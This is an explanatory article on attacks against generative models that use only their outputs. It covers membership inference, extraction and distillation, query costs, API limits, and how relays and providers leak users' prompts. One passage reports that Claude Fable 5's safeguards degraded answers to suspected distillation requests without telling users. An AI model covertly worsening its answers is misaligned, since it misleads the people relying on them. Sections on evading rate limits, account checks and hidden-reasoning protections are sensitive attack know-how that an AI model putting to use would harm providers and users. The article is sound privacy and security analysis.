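# Attacks on generative models using only their outputs

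## What a generative model's outputs can tell an attacker

A generative model is a machine-learning system that produces new text, images or data records resembling the ones it learned from. Each output is called a sample. Chatbots and image services give samples to anyone who asks, and organisations that hold sensitive records sometimes publish artificial ones in their place. Outsiders can get a model's samples far more easily than its inner workings or training data, but the samples carry information about both. From samples alone, attackers can try to work out whether a certain person's record was in the training data, guess facts about people, recover whole training items, or build a copy of the model under attack, which is called the target model.

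### Four kinds of generative model

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns a random vector, the latent code, into a sample. The discriminator scores real and generated items by how real they look. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, write the training as a game over one quantity, the average of log D(x) over real items x plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over latent codes z, where G is the generator and D the discriminator. Training alternates between adjusting D to raise this quantity and adjusting G to lower it, until neither improves. Developers then usually discard the discriminator and keep the generator.

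A variational autoencoder (VAE) also has two networks, but they are trained towards the same goal. An encoder compresses each training item into a short latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the item from the code. Training penalises both bad reconstructions and codes that stray from a simple bell-shaped distribution. Because of the second penalty, the decoder can turn a random code from that distribution into a plausible new item.

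Diffusion models have largely displaced GANs for generating images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) describes them as nothing more than image denoisers. During training, a program mixes a clean image x with random noise ε to get √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, where a runs from 1 (no noise) down to 0 (only noise), and the network learns to predict ε. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time. Many of these models also take a text prompt. The training matters for privacy because a diffusion model learns directly to reconstruct the training images, whereas a GAN's generator never receives a training image as input and learns about the real data only through the discriminator's feedback.

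A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it: P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × P(t₃ | t₁, t₂), and so on. To write, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers often take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further on a smaller, sometimes private, collection. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2025) studies leaks from that smaller collection.

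### Why samples resemble the training data so closely

All of these models are meant to produce samples whose distribution is close to that of the training data, and so to that of the real world. Sun and colleagues write this as P_generated ≈ P_train ≈ P_real. The developer wants the samples to match the real world, but the model learns only from the training set, so whatever is peculiar to that set can end up in the samples.

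*GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2020) turns this into an attack. It assumes that the more likely the generator is to produce an item, the more likely that item was in the training set, and it estimates the generator's likelihood of producing an item from the distance between that item and the nearest sample. The attack works best against models that overfit, meaning that they fit accidents of their training items that do not hold in the wider population. Against GANs trained on 512 or fewer celebrity photographs, it was close to perfect on two designs, but it weakened as the training set grew. At 20,000 photographs, it did barely better than chance on two of the four designs tested, and Chen and colleagues suspect that this was because those two made poor pictures. *Synth-MIA* (Ward, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also found that higher-quality samples leaked more, in tables of artificial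 records across 48 datasets and nine model designs, which is a problem for anyone who wants samples that are both useful and private.

Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce a training item exactly or nearly so. It overlaps with overfitting, but Ward and colleagues distinguish the traces they leave. Memorisation puts a sample unusually close to one training record, while overfitting of the distribution can make samples too common in a region where the training set happened to have many records, even if no sample copies a record. An attacker usually needs other data from the same population to detect this overfitting. Deleting near-copies of training records before publishing a generated dataset would therefore not remove everything an attacker can use.

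Marion and Wu (2026) explain in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that a diffusion model that fitted its training set perfectly would output only near-copies of it, whereas a classifier can fit its training set perfectly and still do well on new cases. Diffusion models seem to avoid constant copying largely because training stops early enough. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale faces. The pictures became good after about 100,000 training steps, however many faces there were. Copies began to appear only after about 300 steps per face, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 faces and 3 million for 10,000. Stopping between those two points gives good pictures and few copies. Marion and Wu consider the role of timing largely settled, and conjecture that most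 practical training runs end long before copying would begin. This reasoning applies to the training set as a whole, but an image that occurs many times in it is much more likely to be memorised, which is why Nasr and colleagues targeted duplicated images when they searched a large commercial-scale model for copies.

Another difficulty with text is that a model can produce a training item without having memorised it. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training text that states the value of 2 to the power of 100. A model that can do arithmetic might print the right number without having seen it. They therefore count as "unintended memorisation" only the information a model holds about its particular dataset beyond what it has learned about the general process that produced the data. They estimated a capacity of about 3.6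 bits per parameter by training models on random strings, where there is nothing general to learn.

If that figure holds for models larger than those Morris and colleagues tested, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 3.6 gigabytes. They mention a model of that size trained on about 7 terabytes of text, roughly two thousand times as much, so the model cannot have stored most of the text word for word. They predict that reliable membership inference on the average item is not possible for most modern language models. The prediction does not cover unusual or repeated items.

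### What the attacker has to work with

Sun and colleagues list four things an attacker might know about a GAN or VAE:

- The training data and the training algorithm. Someone with access to these is more or less an insider, and could corrupt the model as well as spy on it.
- The model's parameters, which developers sometimes publish. This is the "white-box" case.
- The latent code. Some services let users adjust it to control the result, and an attacker may also simply know which distribution the codes come from. Sun and colleagues call this "partial black-box".
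- The generated data. This is the easiest to get, either by querying the model through its API (the interface through which a program sends requests and receives samples) or from "an unknowing user" who hands the samples over. An attacker with nothing else is "black-box".

The survey covers only GANs and VAEs, and Sun and colleagues knew of no attack that recovered training data from either. Nasr and colleagues have since generated about a million images from each of five published GANs and found 49 to 150 near-copies of training images per model.

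Papers differ on what a "black-box" attacker can do. In *GAN-Leaks*, the "full black-box" attacker collects samples without any control over the input. For Nasr and colleagues, a black-box attacker can enter any prompt but can't control the random noise. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) also lets the attacker adapt each prompt to the images already returned. In *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild*, Yi and Li (2026) use the term for an attacker who prompts a language model and sees only the text it returns, as with most commercial APIs. They use "grey-box" if the attacker also sees how the model splits text into tokens, or the probability of each token.

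*TAPAS* (Houssiau, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), a toolbox for testing artificial datasets, is the outlier because its black-box attacker knows the generating algorithm exactly and can run it on any data. The attacker can therefore generate artificial datasets from data with and without a certain person's record, and learn to tell them apart. Someone who had only downloaded a file could not do this. Houssiau and colleagues call an attacker who knows nothing about the generator "no-box". Two papers that report a successful black-box attack can therefore be describing very different dangers.

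The narrower term "sample-only access" means that the attacker has the target model's outputs but not its parameters, output probabilities or training data. It covers two kinds of attacker. A passive attacker has a fixed set of samples and cannot request more. In the strictest version, which *When Tables Leak* (2025) adopts, the attacker finds a synthetic table on a data-sharing site, has no comparison data and does not know what model made the table. Hu and Pang (2021) point out in *Model Extraction and Defenses on Generative Adversarial Networks* that how well a passive attacker can copy a model depends largely on how much the owner released. The other kind of attacker chooses the queries. The attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), for instance, has to request many continuations of the passage being tested, so a passive attacker could not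 run it.

A passive attacker, who cannot choose the model's inputs, is weaker than one who can. Chen and colleagues' attack worked better on every GAN they tried when the attacker could choose the latent code. Meeus and colleagues planted test records in a language model's training data and compared an attacker who had only artificial text with one who could query the model. A record had to occur eight times as often to be as exposed to the first attacker as to the second. The second attacker also saw the model's output scores, which sample-only access rules out, so the gap between passive and querying attackers who see only samples is probably smaller.

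### What the attacker wants

The names of the main attacks are fairly stable, and the definitions here follow the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards agency. The examples use a hypothetical model trained on a hospital's cancer records.

| Attack | What the attacker works out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given item was in the training data | Whether a certain person was a patient |
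| Attribute inference | An unknown fact about one person, from known facts and the samples | A patient's diagnosis, given age and postcode |
| Property inference | A fact about the training set as a whole | The share of women among the patients |
| Training-data extraction | The training items themselves | A patient's complete record |
| Model extraction | A copy of the model's behaviour | A second generator of similar records |

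The harm from membership inference, which may look like the mildest of these attacks, depends on the dataset. Ward and colleagues imagine an insurance company using a hospital's public set of artificial cancer records to test whether a new applicant was among the real patients; a positive result would reveal the applicant's diagnosis.

### How to tell whether an attack works

A membership attack normally computes a score for each item and labels the item a member if the score passes some threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members it labels as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it labels as members. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

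The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of correct answers on a test with equally many members and non-members. Guessing gives 50%. Another common measure is the area under the curve, or AUC, which combines the results at all possible thresholds. It equals the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (Chen and colleagues' near-perfect result on small training sets was an AUC above 0.95.)

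Both are averages, and averages can hide what matters. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. With 100,000 people, Attack A is certain about 100 of them and tosses a coin for the other 99,900, so it gets about 100 + 49,950 = 50,050 right. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person, so it also gets about 50,050 right. The two are equally accurate, but only Attack A reveals anything useful, because it exposes 100 people beyond doubt.

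Real attacks can also look accurate overall without reliably identifying members. Carlini and colleagues tested a simple attack on an image classifier, and it was 60% accurate. When they set the threshold so that only 0.1% of non-members would be wrongly flagged as members, it found no members. It could confidently recognise only non-members. They therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

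An attacker trying to identify whose data trained a model needs a very low false-positive rate when few of the people tested are in the training data. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients and an attacker tests all million residents of the city. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the attacker wrongly flags about 50,000 people, so even if the attack finds every patient, only about one in fifty of the people flagged is a patient. At a rate of 0.001%, the attacker wrongly flags about ten people. If the attack then finds just 100 of the patients, about nine in ten of the people flagged are patients.

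Newer work often follows the advice. *LeakBoost* (2026), for example, reports AUC only as a supplement. But Yi and Li still use AUC as their main measure, and their results show how far it can diverge from the share of members found at a low false-positive rate. One version of their attack reached an AUC of 0.837 on the language model OPT-6.7B with 128-word passages. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it found 5.8% of the members, compared with 5% for guessing. On Pythia-6.9B, the same version had a slightly higher AUC of 0.894 but found 45.2%. Papers also differ on what counts as a low false-positive rate. Yi and Li use 5%, while Ward and colleagues report results at 10%, which in the city above would mean almost 100,000 false accusations.

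## Collecting samples through a query API

An attacker collects samples from a hosted model with a program that sends requests to the model's query API and saves the responses. How much the attacker learns depends on which parts of the request they control, what the provider returns and how many requests they can afford.

### What the attacker sends

The simplest request has no input and returns one sample. For example, an image service built on a GAN can respond to each request by drawing a random latent code, running the generator and returning the picture. The attacker controls only the number of samples, so their only advantage over someone who downloaded a fixed set is that they can always get more.

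Some generators also accept a class label, such as "church" or "kitchen". If a model has a thousand equally common classes and a picture can appear in only one, asking for that class makes the picture a thousand times as likely on each query.

An attacker who controls the latent code can search for one that produces a sample close to a particular photograph. They submit a code, measure the distance between the resulting sample and the photograph, change the code slightly, and keep the change if the distance shrinks. Chen and colleagues note that developers have a commercial reason to give users control over the code, because it is useful for tasks such as editing a face.

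Language models and most current image models take a text prompt, and many also accept pictures. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main text API, lists text, images and files as inputs. OpenAI's image models also edit uploaded pictures, so an attacker can submit a suspected training image and compare the edited version with the original.

Chat services restrict prompts that the model continues directly, which are useful for privacy attacks. Older APIs had a "completions" endpoint that continued whatever text it received, which made it ideal for testing whether a model knew the rest of a passage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification of a model released in September 2026, lists that endpoint as unsupported. Anthropic removed its own version from its Python software in August 2026, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Another method was to write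 the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects such requests, according to *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. The attacker now has to instruct the model to continue the text, and the model may paraphrase, comment or refuse.

### Settings, and what comes back

A language model's temperature setting changes how often it picks unlikely tokens. The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at T = 1, these become about 99% and 1% at T = 0.5, and 75% and 25% at T = 2. An attacker looking for a passage the model has strongly memorised would lower the temperature, and one who wants variety would raise it. A related setting, top_p, discards the least likely tokens before the draw. At 0.99, the program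 keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 99%.

Providers have removed many of these settings. GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature or top_p and returns no token probabilities, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. The same restriction applies to every GPT-6 model when it reasons, which means writing out hidden working before its answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings from any request with reasoning on. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, but developers can turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest model in the family, so an attacker can apparently still get token probabilities there.

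Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes stricter limits for developers who reach Claude through OpenAI's software. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature below 1 and any top_p other than 0.99, and the interface lowers temperatures above 1 to 1. The interface returns one answer per request, so a thousand answers to one prompt take a thousand requests. It also ignores the "seed", a number that on some systems makes a random draw repeatable, and always leaves the field for token probabilities empty. A temperature of 1 does help the attacker in one way, because the samples follow the model's own probabilities, apart from the unlikely tokens that top_p removes. The frequency of an answer is therefore a fair estimate of how likely the model is to give it.

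No setting described in Anthropic's *Thinking* returns Claude's raw reasoning. The user gets either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, along with an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back in later turns. Anthropic charges for every hidden token, so the user can estimate the length of the reasoning from the bill. Several Claude models may also refuse if a user tries to get them to reveal their reasoning in the answer.

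Attackers have tried to get around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, of asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Another model can learn from this written reasoning, though it may not match the reasoning that produced the answer.

### Query strategies

To learn what a model produces in general, an attacker repeatedly requests samples without a prompt. Each sample is a new draw from the model's whole distribution, so common kinds of output appear often and rare ones hardly ever. This method suits GANs, and *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* used it to find GAN samples that nearly copied training images.

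For a question about one passage or person, the attacker sends the same prompt many times and counts how often a given word comes next. If the word comes next in 30 of 100 answers, its estimated probability is 30%. The typical error is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability and n the number of answers, so here it is about 4.6 percentage points. Rare words require far more answers. If the true probability is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 100,000 answers to reduce the typical error to 0.01 percentage points. An API that returned token probabilities would often give the number in one request. Withholding them therefore makes the probabilities of likely words slightly harder to measure and those of rare words much harder, but it doesn't hide either completely.

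An attacker copying a language model needs many different prompts on the skill that the copy should learn. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to base its findings on real data, with complete reasoning. The prompt looks ordinary on its own, but Anthropic says it saw variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A program can easily produce that many by combining lists. For example, 200 subjects, 50 questions and 10 phrasings make 100,000 prompts. The attacker can use the answers as training data, or ask the model to invent tasks on which another model can practise.

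### How many queries a rare output takes

Suppose that a certain output, such as a memorised home address, has probability p of appearing in one answer. One query misses it with probability 1 − p. If the queries are independent, n of them all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each query produces a given output with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent queries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is very close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small. If p is one in a million, a million queries will produce the output once on average, but the chance of seeing it at all is only about 63%, because some attackers would see it two or three times and others never. Three million queries raise the chance to about 95%, and in general a 95% chance takes about 3/p queries.

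OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and a hundredth of that for GPT-6 Luna. If each query uses 50 input tokens and 200 output tokens, including any hidden reasoning, one Astra query costs 50 × $0.00001 + 200 × $0.00005 = $0.0105.

| Queries | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million output | Cost on GPT-6 Astra | Cost on GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
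| 100,000 | 10% | $1,050 | $10.50 |
| 1 million | 63% | $10,500 | $105 |
| 3 million | 95% | $31,500 | $315 |
| 5 million | 99% | $52,500 | $525 |

OpenAI halves the price of Astra for requests sent in batches. Hidden reasoning can raise the cost. Claude Fable 5.1 has the same prices as Astra and can always use reasoning, so if it wrote 1,000 hidden tokens before each answer, a million queries would cost another $50,000.

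Improving the prompt saves more money than switching to a cheaper model, though a passive attacker can't choose the prompt. If the attacker knows the person's name, and adding it to the prompt raises the chance that the model outputs the address from one in a million to one in a thousand, about 3,000 queries give the same 95% chance of getting the address, for $31.50 on Astra.

The calculation assumes that the attacker would recognise the address on seeing it, which is often the harder part. It also assumes that queries are independent, which watermarking might make less accurate. Newer Claude models put a hidden statistical pattern in their text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words, rather than an ordinary random number, settle choices between similarly good words. If the same preceding words always led to the same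 choice, repeated answers to one prompt would vary less than the formula assumes. Anthropic reports no effect on quality or creativity, but doesn't give a figure for how much repeated answers vary.

### When more samples stop helping

Duplicates are the most predictable waste of queries. If a model has 100,000 equally likely outputs, the first 100,000 queries find about 63,000 of them, the next 100,000 add about 23,000, and the 100,000 after that add fewer than 9,000. Real models produce some outputs much more often than others, so repeats appear sooner. Duplicates still help an attacker who is estimating a probability, but they add little to a training set.

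Some training items never appear in the outputs an attacker collects. Chen and colleagues point out that GANs often fail to produce anything like certain training items, so the probability that any given sample resembles one of them is close to zero, however many samples the attacker collects. Sampling text with a top_p of 0.99 has a similar effect. If a memorised passage contains even one token that falls in the discarded tail, the model can't produce the passage from that prompt.

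Collecting more samples also can't correct the target model's errors. Hu and Pang trained copies of two GAN designs and got acceptable results from about 50,000 samples. Further queries did little to bring the copies closer to the original training data, because the samples reflected the target generator's flaws. The copies got closer when Hu and Pang added some of the real training data, which an attacker with sample-only access doesn't have.

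An attacker querying a commercial model may receive answers from a different model. Safety classifiers screen requests to Claude Fable 5.1, for example, and a developer can have another model answer any that are blocked. Unless the attacker checks which model wrote each answer, the sample will then mix outputs from both. Refusals also distort the sample because they remove only certain subjects. OpenAI's API labels refusals separately, which makes them easy to delete, but the sample still lacks answers on those subjects.

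WinBuzzer (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5's original safeguards could degrade or alter answers to suspected distillation requests (those used to train one model on another's outputs) without telling the user. Anthropic apologised in June 2026 and said that flagged requests would visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anyone who collected answers before then could have unknowingly saved deliberately worsened ones, and collecting more would not have revealed the problem.

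Ordinary updates cause a milder version of this. OpenAI's model name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI changed that model in June, August and October 2026, so samples collected under the name over several months come from several models. Web search can also mislead, because a model with search switched on can quote a page it has just found, and such a quote is not evidence of what it was trained on.

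### Limits, terms and account checks

Rate limits cap the number of queries in a given time, so on their own they mostly just slow a large attack. OpenAI's lowest listed tier for GPT-6 Astra allows 5,000 requests and 1 million tokens per minute. At 250 tokens per query, the token limit allows 4,000 queries per minute, so a million queries take a little over four hours. The highest listed tier allows 15,000 requests per minute, which cuts the time to just over an hour. OpenAI also sets monthly usage limits, which may stop a new customer sooner, but it automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they buy more credit, so an attacker can get higher limits by paying more.

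Hu and Pang recommend limiting queries as a defence against copying. A low enough cap would work against an attacker with one account, but an attacker with ten accounts gets ten times the allowance, so the cap's effectiveness depends on how well the provider checks who opens accounts. Identity checks make each extra account slower and more expensive to get. They also help a provider connect queries that look harmless separately, if it keeps those queries. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.1, so an attacker who queries it normally leaves a record, while someone who downloads published samples leaves none with the model's provider.

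Terms of use give a provider grounds to close an account, but they don't block requests. For example, Anthropic, which does not sell access to Claude in China, said that the accounts it linked to distillation had broken its terms and regional restrictions. Customers a provider turns away can still buy access through a relay, a reseller's server that forwards their requests through the reseller's own accounts.

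## Samples that users supply without knowing it

The operator of a relay can save every prompt and answer that passes through the server. Anyone who obtains these records has samples from the target model without having sent it a query. Strangers also get people's exchanges when an AI company quietly passes its customers' requests to a rival, when an intruder copies traffic at a hosting firm, and when users post their chats and pictures online.

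### Relays that keep a copy

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes a trade with several layers. Merchants at the top sell virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Other traders pool dozens or hundreds of these accounts and switch to a new one when a provider blocks the one in use. The relay adds a Chinese-language shop front, billing and customer support, though the same operator often runs both the pool and the relay. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) found resellers advertising openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and taking payment in yuan. Six of about 30 tenants in one Beijing office building are in this business, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

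One package in Lenhard's study offered Anthropic credit with a list price of $3,333 for 425 yuan, or about $60, a discount of roughly 98%. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays he tracks all had median discounts above 94%. An operator paying list price would lose money at these rates. Operators get cheaper access by collecting free trials, using stolen cards, reversing card payments after using the credit, or sending requests through companies' poorly guarded support chatbots. SOCRadar, a security company, also lists resold student quotas and subscriptions split among several users, and describes the margins as thin. Thin margins give operators a reason to sell users' exchanges with the models as well as access to them.

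Relay operators can read the requests they carry because the encryption on a customer's connection ends at the relay. The relay has to open each request to bill for it and attach one of its own account keys. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China ...* that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. All but 58 of the first group ran one of two programs by the same developer, and the newer program includes a feature for auditing prompts.

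Team Cymru measured the volume of the traffic but couldn't read its contents. Over eight days in August, more than 4,000 IP addresses in China and Hong Kong uploaded about 14 terabytes to 304 relays at a few American hosts. Seventeen relays sent 81 gigabytes directly to Anthropic's API and received only 1.4 gigabytes back. Large-scale automated querying could explain those figures, but so could ordinary programmers using coding assistants, which send whole files and the conversation so far with each request. Someone collecting answers to train on would presumably want more output for that much input.

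There is much less evidence that operators sell what they save. In the clearest case, Anthropic said in a September 2026 threat report that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors. The transcripts came from people who had used Claude through other firms' apps or routing services, which logged the exchanges and sold them. SenseTime had also used Claude to write its training pipeline, which may be how Anthropic could see what went into it.

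Anthropic also accuses MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running a relay through a shell company. The relay sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own, and Anthropic concludes that MiniMax set it up to harvest exchanges. That is plausible, but a reseller that only wanted to make money from models Chinese customers can't buy directly might sell the same ones. Lenhard's evidence for a big trade in distillation is weaker still, because it consists of anonymous forum posts, including one poster's claim that distillation is an industry worth billions of yuan.

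Independent tests have caught some operators reading their customers' prompts. Coin Insider reports that researchers tested 428 routers, which forward requests as relays do, by planting cloud credentials as bait, and 17 of the routers touched them. The test would miss an operator who only saved the exchanges to sell later, so 17 is a minimum.

### Requests passed to a rival's model

According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Unlike people who buy from a relay, these customers apparently did not know that a third party was handling their traffic. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six requests a day, which would look like light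 personal use.

Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. To get Claude's hidden reasoning, it also saved the coded reference that comes with each answer, opened a new session and got Claude to convert the reference back into readable text. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used the same method and also forwarded customers' requests, but more selectively. DeepSeek looked for signs that a request came from a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, tagged those users, and routed some of them to Claude Opus. Their sessions would show a model working through real programming jobs, which is valuable for training a coding model.

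The phone maker Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, but it saved the sessions and replayed them through Claude to make training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 such requests from over 1,500 accounts. It suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended a free trial of one model partly to collect sessions from developers abroad.

The forwarded requests contained information that users would not have wanted to share. An engineer using Kimi to build a system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise exposed working credentials from several major companies, and requests forwarded by DeepSeek included credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic knows this because the prompts reached its servers. Each forwarded request gave the user's data to two companies, including one the user had never dealt with.

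Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't inspect the records behind its account of the rerouting. US agencies have made some of the same accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns ...* (2026) accuses six companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of training on American models' outputs, and describes their use of relays and of aggregators that hide the user's identity. This supports Anthropic's claim about distillation more than its claim that customers received Claude's answers under another name.

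Outsiders could partly test the second claim by comparing a service's answers with those of the model it advertises. The blogger gogoduck912 describes such an audit of 17 popular API resellers. The auditors checked features such as knowledge cutoff and patterns of refusal, and found that nearly half were not running the model they charged for. The method would work less well on Kimi. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, as Anthropic alleges, Kimi's answers might look like Claude's.

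### Leaks at the firms that run the models

Many developers reach models through an aggregator such as OpenRouter, which offers a single API and passes each request to one of many inference providers, the firms that run the models. Customers can restrict their requests to providers that promise Zero Data Retention, which means not routinely storing prompts and answers after processing them.

According to Moore's *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026), the security company Dragos tested how well providers protect this traffic by putting a unique web link and a set of fake Amazon cloud credentials in each of about two million prompts. If anyone opened the link or tried the credentials, Dragos could tell which prompt they had read and where Dragos had sent it.

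The bait revealed breaches at three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, an intruder took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The provider had rejected some of those requests before they reached a model, so the intruder was probably copying traffic where it arrived. An intruder in that position gets the prompts but not necessarily the answers.

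Users' requests have also leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace, individual sellers offered models at the lowest prices and logged the requests they received. One seller, working from a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts planted as bait and tried by hand to log in with them. Some of the bait had reached the marketplace through a router that forwarded part of its traffic there without telling customers.

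Dragos also found that a Chinese lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention. Dragos's write-up doesn't name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax replied on 24 November that a security monitor had extracted links from forwarded requests, stored them and automatically visited some. MiniMax said it had disabled the monitor on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. Apart from the link visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

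An automatic link checker could explain most visits to the links, but probably not everything Dragos saw. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one of its prompts, someone posted the prompt's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the prompt. The report doesn't identify that person's employer.

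OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced the removal of three unnamed providers. OpenRouter also withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. Some of these measures were precautions, and the investigation found no breach of OpenRouter itself. Together AI was one of the providers that published a notice. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that an AI coding agent posted a credential on GitHub. An intruder used it to download customer prompts that the company had saved for software testing, including five of Dragos's decoys.

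All of Dragos's bait was in prompts, so the experiment gives little evidence of how many answers leaked. The answers were certainly exposed, since every server on the route can read the whole exchange. OpenRouter warned users by email that third parties may have read the outputs of MiniMax's models as well as the prompts, according to 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. The experiment was also best at catching thieves who wanted passwords, because someone copying exchanges to train a model would have had no reason to try the credentials.

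### Outputs that people publish

Much of what an attacker might want is already public. ShareGPT was a website where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. In 2023 a group of university researchers called LMSYS collected about 70,000 of these conversations and used them to train Vicuna, a chatbot based on Meta's LLaMA model. They estimated that training the larger version cost about $300. Users knew their posts were public, but probably few expected them to be used as training data.

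Some people even misjudge who can read what they share. Fast Company reported in July 2025 that Google's search results included nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations. Users had created links to these conversations and ticked a box that made them discoverable, perhaps without realising what the box meant. OpenAI soon removed the option.

Pictures can come with more information than text does. For *DiffusionDB* (2022), Wang, Montoya and colleagues gathered 14 million images from the public chat server where users typed prompts for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The collection has each image's prompt and settings, including the random seed. Pictures reposted on social media have usually lost all of this information.

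Organisations that publish synthetic records in place of sensitive ones usually believe that doing so reveals nothing about the real people, who often don't know that the dataset exists.

People don't always check the data they publish. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and data, and found 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets. The scan covered all kinds of data, so it doesn't show how many of the credentials were in model outputs.

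### How these samples differ from queried ones

| Route | Who gets the exchange | What the user probably believed |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | The operator, and anyone who buys its logs | The relay only passes messages on |
| Rerouted request | The company the user chose and the rival whose model answered | The chosen company's own model answered |
| Leak at a provider | An intruder, or a seller who logs requests | The provider would delete the exchange or keep it private |
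| Publication | Anyone | Friends or interested strangers would look at it |

An attacker who queries a model picks a prompt x and learns about P(y | x), the probability that the model answers y. Someone who obtains a pile of other people's answers sees each answer y with a frequency of

Σ Q(x) × P(y | x)

where the sum runs over all prompts and Q(x) is the share of users' requests that consist of the prompt x. The attacker usually doesn't know Q. If a woman's home address appears in ten of a million answers, the model may have memorised it, or she may have pasted it into ten requests for help with a letter. Only the first would reveal anything about the training data. An attacker who has the prompts can check whether the address was in them, but one who has only the answers can't tell.

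Published samples are also biased because people post the answers they found impressive, funny or alarming. An answer that makes up 1% of an archive might be far rarer in ordinary use.

The attacker may also be wrong about where the samples came from. A reseller can substitute a cheaper model, and Dragos found one marketplace seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Those tokens could change the answers in ways that an attacker would mistake for the target model's normal behavior. The attacker often doesn't know the temperature or other settings either. Collected exchanges are therefore poorly suited to membership inference, which often depends on small differences in probability.

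Saved exchanges from a relay's customers are much better material for training a copy than prompts a developer writes by combining lists. The developer's tasks are imagined, whereas customers bring real ones, with messy files, follow-up questions and complaints when the first answer fails. The exchanges can also show which answers people accepted.

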